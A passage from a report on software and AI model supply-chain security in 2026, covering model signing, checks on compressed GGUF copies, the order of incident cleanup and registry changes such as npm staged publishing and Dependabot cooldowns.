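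The delay hampers projects that release often. LiteLLM relaxed its approval rule for that reason in October 2026, days before the attack.

### What a signature on a model proves

To sign a model, its publisher calculates a checksum for each file and signs the list of checksums with a private key. Anyone can use the matching public certificate to check the signature, then recalculate the checksums and compare them with the list. If everything matches, the files are the same ones that the key's owner signed. This catches models altered on a hub or during download, and imitations that claim to come from a well-known company.

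Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer released the first stable version of a free tool for signing models (Google, 2025). NVIDIA has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Google's model hub Kaggle tested a version that automatically signs each upload with the user's identity. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) lists Kaggle among the hubs that have adopted signing, but describes only a prototype.

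A signature is useful only if somebody checks it. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) finds that companies still have to set up this check themselves on the servers that download models. Red Hat sells a product that can automate it.

The signature also has to cover the right files. Many publishers sign only the weights, which leaves chat templates and configuration files open to tampering, as *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* points out. The system NVIDIA uses covers the whole folder.

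As with packages, a release system that an attacker controls will put a valid signature on an infected model. Keeping the private key in special hardware prevents the attacker from copying it, but the attacker can still use the release system to get signatures from the hardware.

#### Compressed copies

People who run models on their own computers usually download a compressed copy, in which each weight takes up less space. Often someone other than the model's developer made the copy, so the developer's signature doesn't cover it. The person who made the copy can sign it, but their signature doesn't show that the copy faithfully reproduces the original.

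A user could check a compressed GGUF model file by compressing the original model again and comparing the results. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded GGUF repositories and found that none recorded everything needed for an exact match. The missing information was about the software and settings used to build the file, for which the GGUF format has no field.

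Liu and Tsai then tried to recreate files from four repositories. Using only the published information, they matched none of the main compressed files. After they supplied two missing details, a compiler setting and the exact compression recipe, they matched seven of eight files bit for bit. Better records would therefore make this check possible for many models. The check could expose a program hidden behind the weights, like Mir2k's, but not a malicious chat template that the publisher had listed as an input.

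### Cleaning up in the right order

Because of destructive switches like Mini Shai-Hulud's, a company should isolate an infected machine before revoking the stolen tokens. This usually means disconnecting the machine from the network, but that may be a mistake with some malware. The switch in SANDWORM_MODE was off in the samples researchers analysed, but it is meant to trigger when the worm can neither spread nor send out data, and disconnecting the machine prevents both.

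Pausing a virtual machine or cutting the power to a laptop stops any malware running on it. The company can then copy the disk and examine it from a clean machine. However, cutting the power erases the contents of memory, which investigators might have wanted.

Finding the infected machines before revoking the stolen tokens should take minutes, because the attacker can use the tokens from elsewhere in the meantime. If the company can't find every infected machine quickly, it has to weigh the files it might lose by revoking the tokens early against the damage the attacker could do with them. A token that can publish a popular package puts thousands of the package's users at risk, so revoking it immediately is probably right, especially if the company has backups. If the infected machine was a CI runner that no longer exists, there is no reason to wait, because it has no files left to lose.

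After isolation, the work proceeds roughly as follows:

1. Revoke every credential the machine could reach, including those that show no sign of misuse. For a short-lived CI job, CISA advises replacing all the secrets the job received.
2. Rebuild the machine from a clean copy, because malware may have left Git hooks, SSH keys or false MCP servers behind.
3. Issue new credentials from a clean machine, and only to machines that are clean.
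4. Try the old credentials to confirm that they no longer work.

The last step would have shown LiteLLM that its exposed master key still worked. CISA also advises replacing every secret that a compromised build system could reach. Neither of its 2026 alerts mentions destructive switches or the order in which to isolate and revoke.

Hugging Face took similar steps after the July intrusion. It closed the flaws in its dataset workers, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the affected credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. It also tightened the rules on what its clusters will run and advised all users to replace their access tokens. Replacing every credential is disruptive because forgotten services may still use the old ones. GitHub now lets companies revoke all of one user's GitHub credentials at once, but they have to revoke cloud and model-provider keys separately.

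### Who does the work?

Registries and hubs took over some of this work in 2026. Several of the changes protect people automatically, while others work only if maintainers turn them on.

| Change | Date | What users or maintainers must do |
|---|---|---|
| npm adds staged publishing | May 2026 | Turn it on and approve each release |
| Hugging Face accepts releases without a stored token | June 2026 | Register the release job |
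| npm blocks changes from high-impact accounts for 72 hours after a new email address or use of a recovery code | June 2026 | Nothing |
| Dependabot waits three days before proposing ordinary updates | July 2026 | Nothing |
| PyPI refuses new files for releases over 14 days old | July 2026 | Publish a new version instead |
| npm 12 turns off installation scripts | July 2026 | Approve the scripts they need |
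| npm tokens that skip the second proof of identity can no longer publish directly | Expected around January 2027 | Move to trusted or staged publishing |

The last change matters most for worms like Shai-Hulud. According to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026), such tokens will be able to queue a package, but a person will have to approve it.

Defaults reach far more people than optional settings do. Dependabot had offered an optional wait since July 2025. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that only 135 of 1,462 popular repositories that used Dependabot, about 9 percent, had adopted the wait by the end of April 2026. Of the 75 that adopted it purely for security, 43 were responding to a warning from an automatic code checker. None of the 135 dropped the wait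 entirely during the study, so it doesn't seem to have been much of a burden. GitHub made a three-day wait the default in July 2026. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* acknowledges that waiting does little against dormant backdoors or a compromised build system.

Vanderlee and Carrera's advice suits a large company. It includes inventories of every build tool, a board that approves software changes and a private package index. A team of three can't do all that, but it can use lock files, wait several days before installing new package releases, keep package-publishing tokens off its laptops and try new models on a machine without credentials. These steps mostly require an afternoon of configuration and some patience with delayed updates.

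Waiting also leaves the work of examining new releases to other people. PyPI has one full-time safety engineer, Mike Fiedler, who handles malware reports with a few volunteers and outside researchers. They received more than 2,000 reports in 2025, closing 66 percent within four hours and 92 percent within a day, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook. The remaining 8 percent, or at least 160 reports, took longer than the one-day wait that some package managers now use by default.
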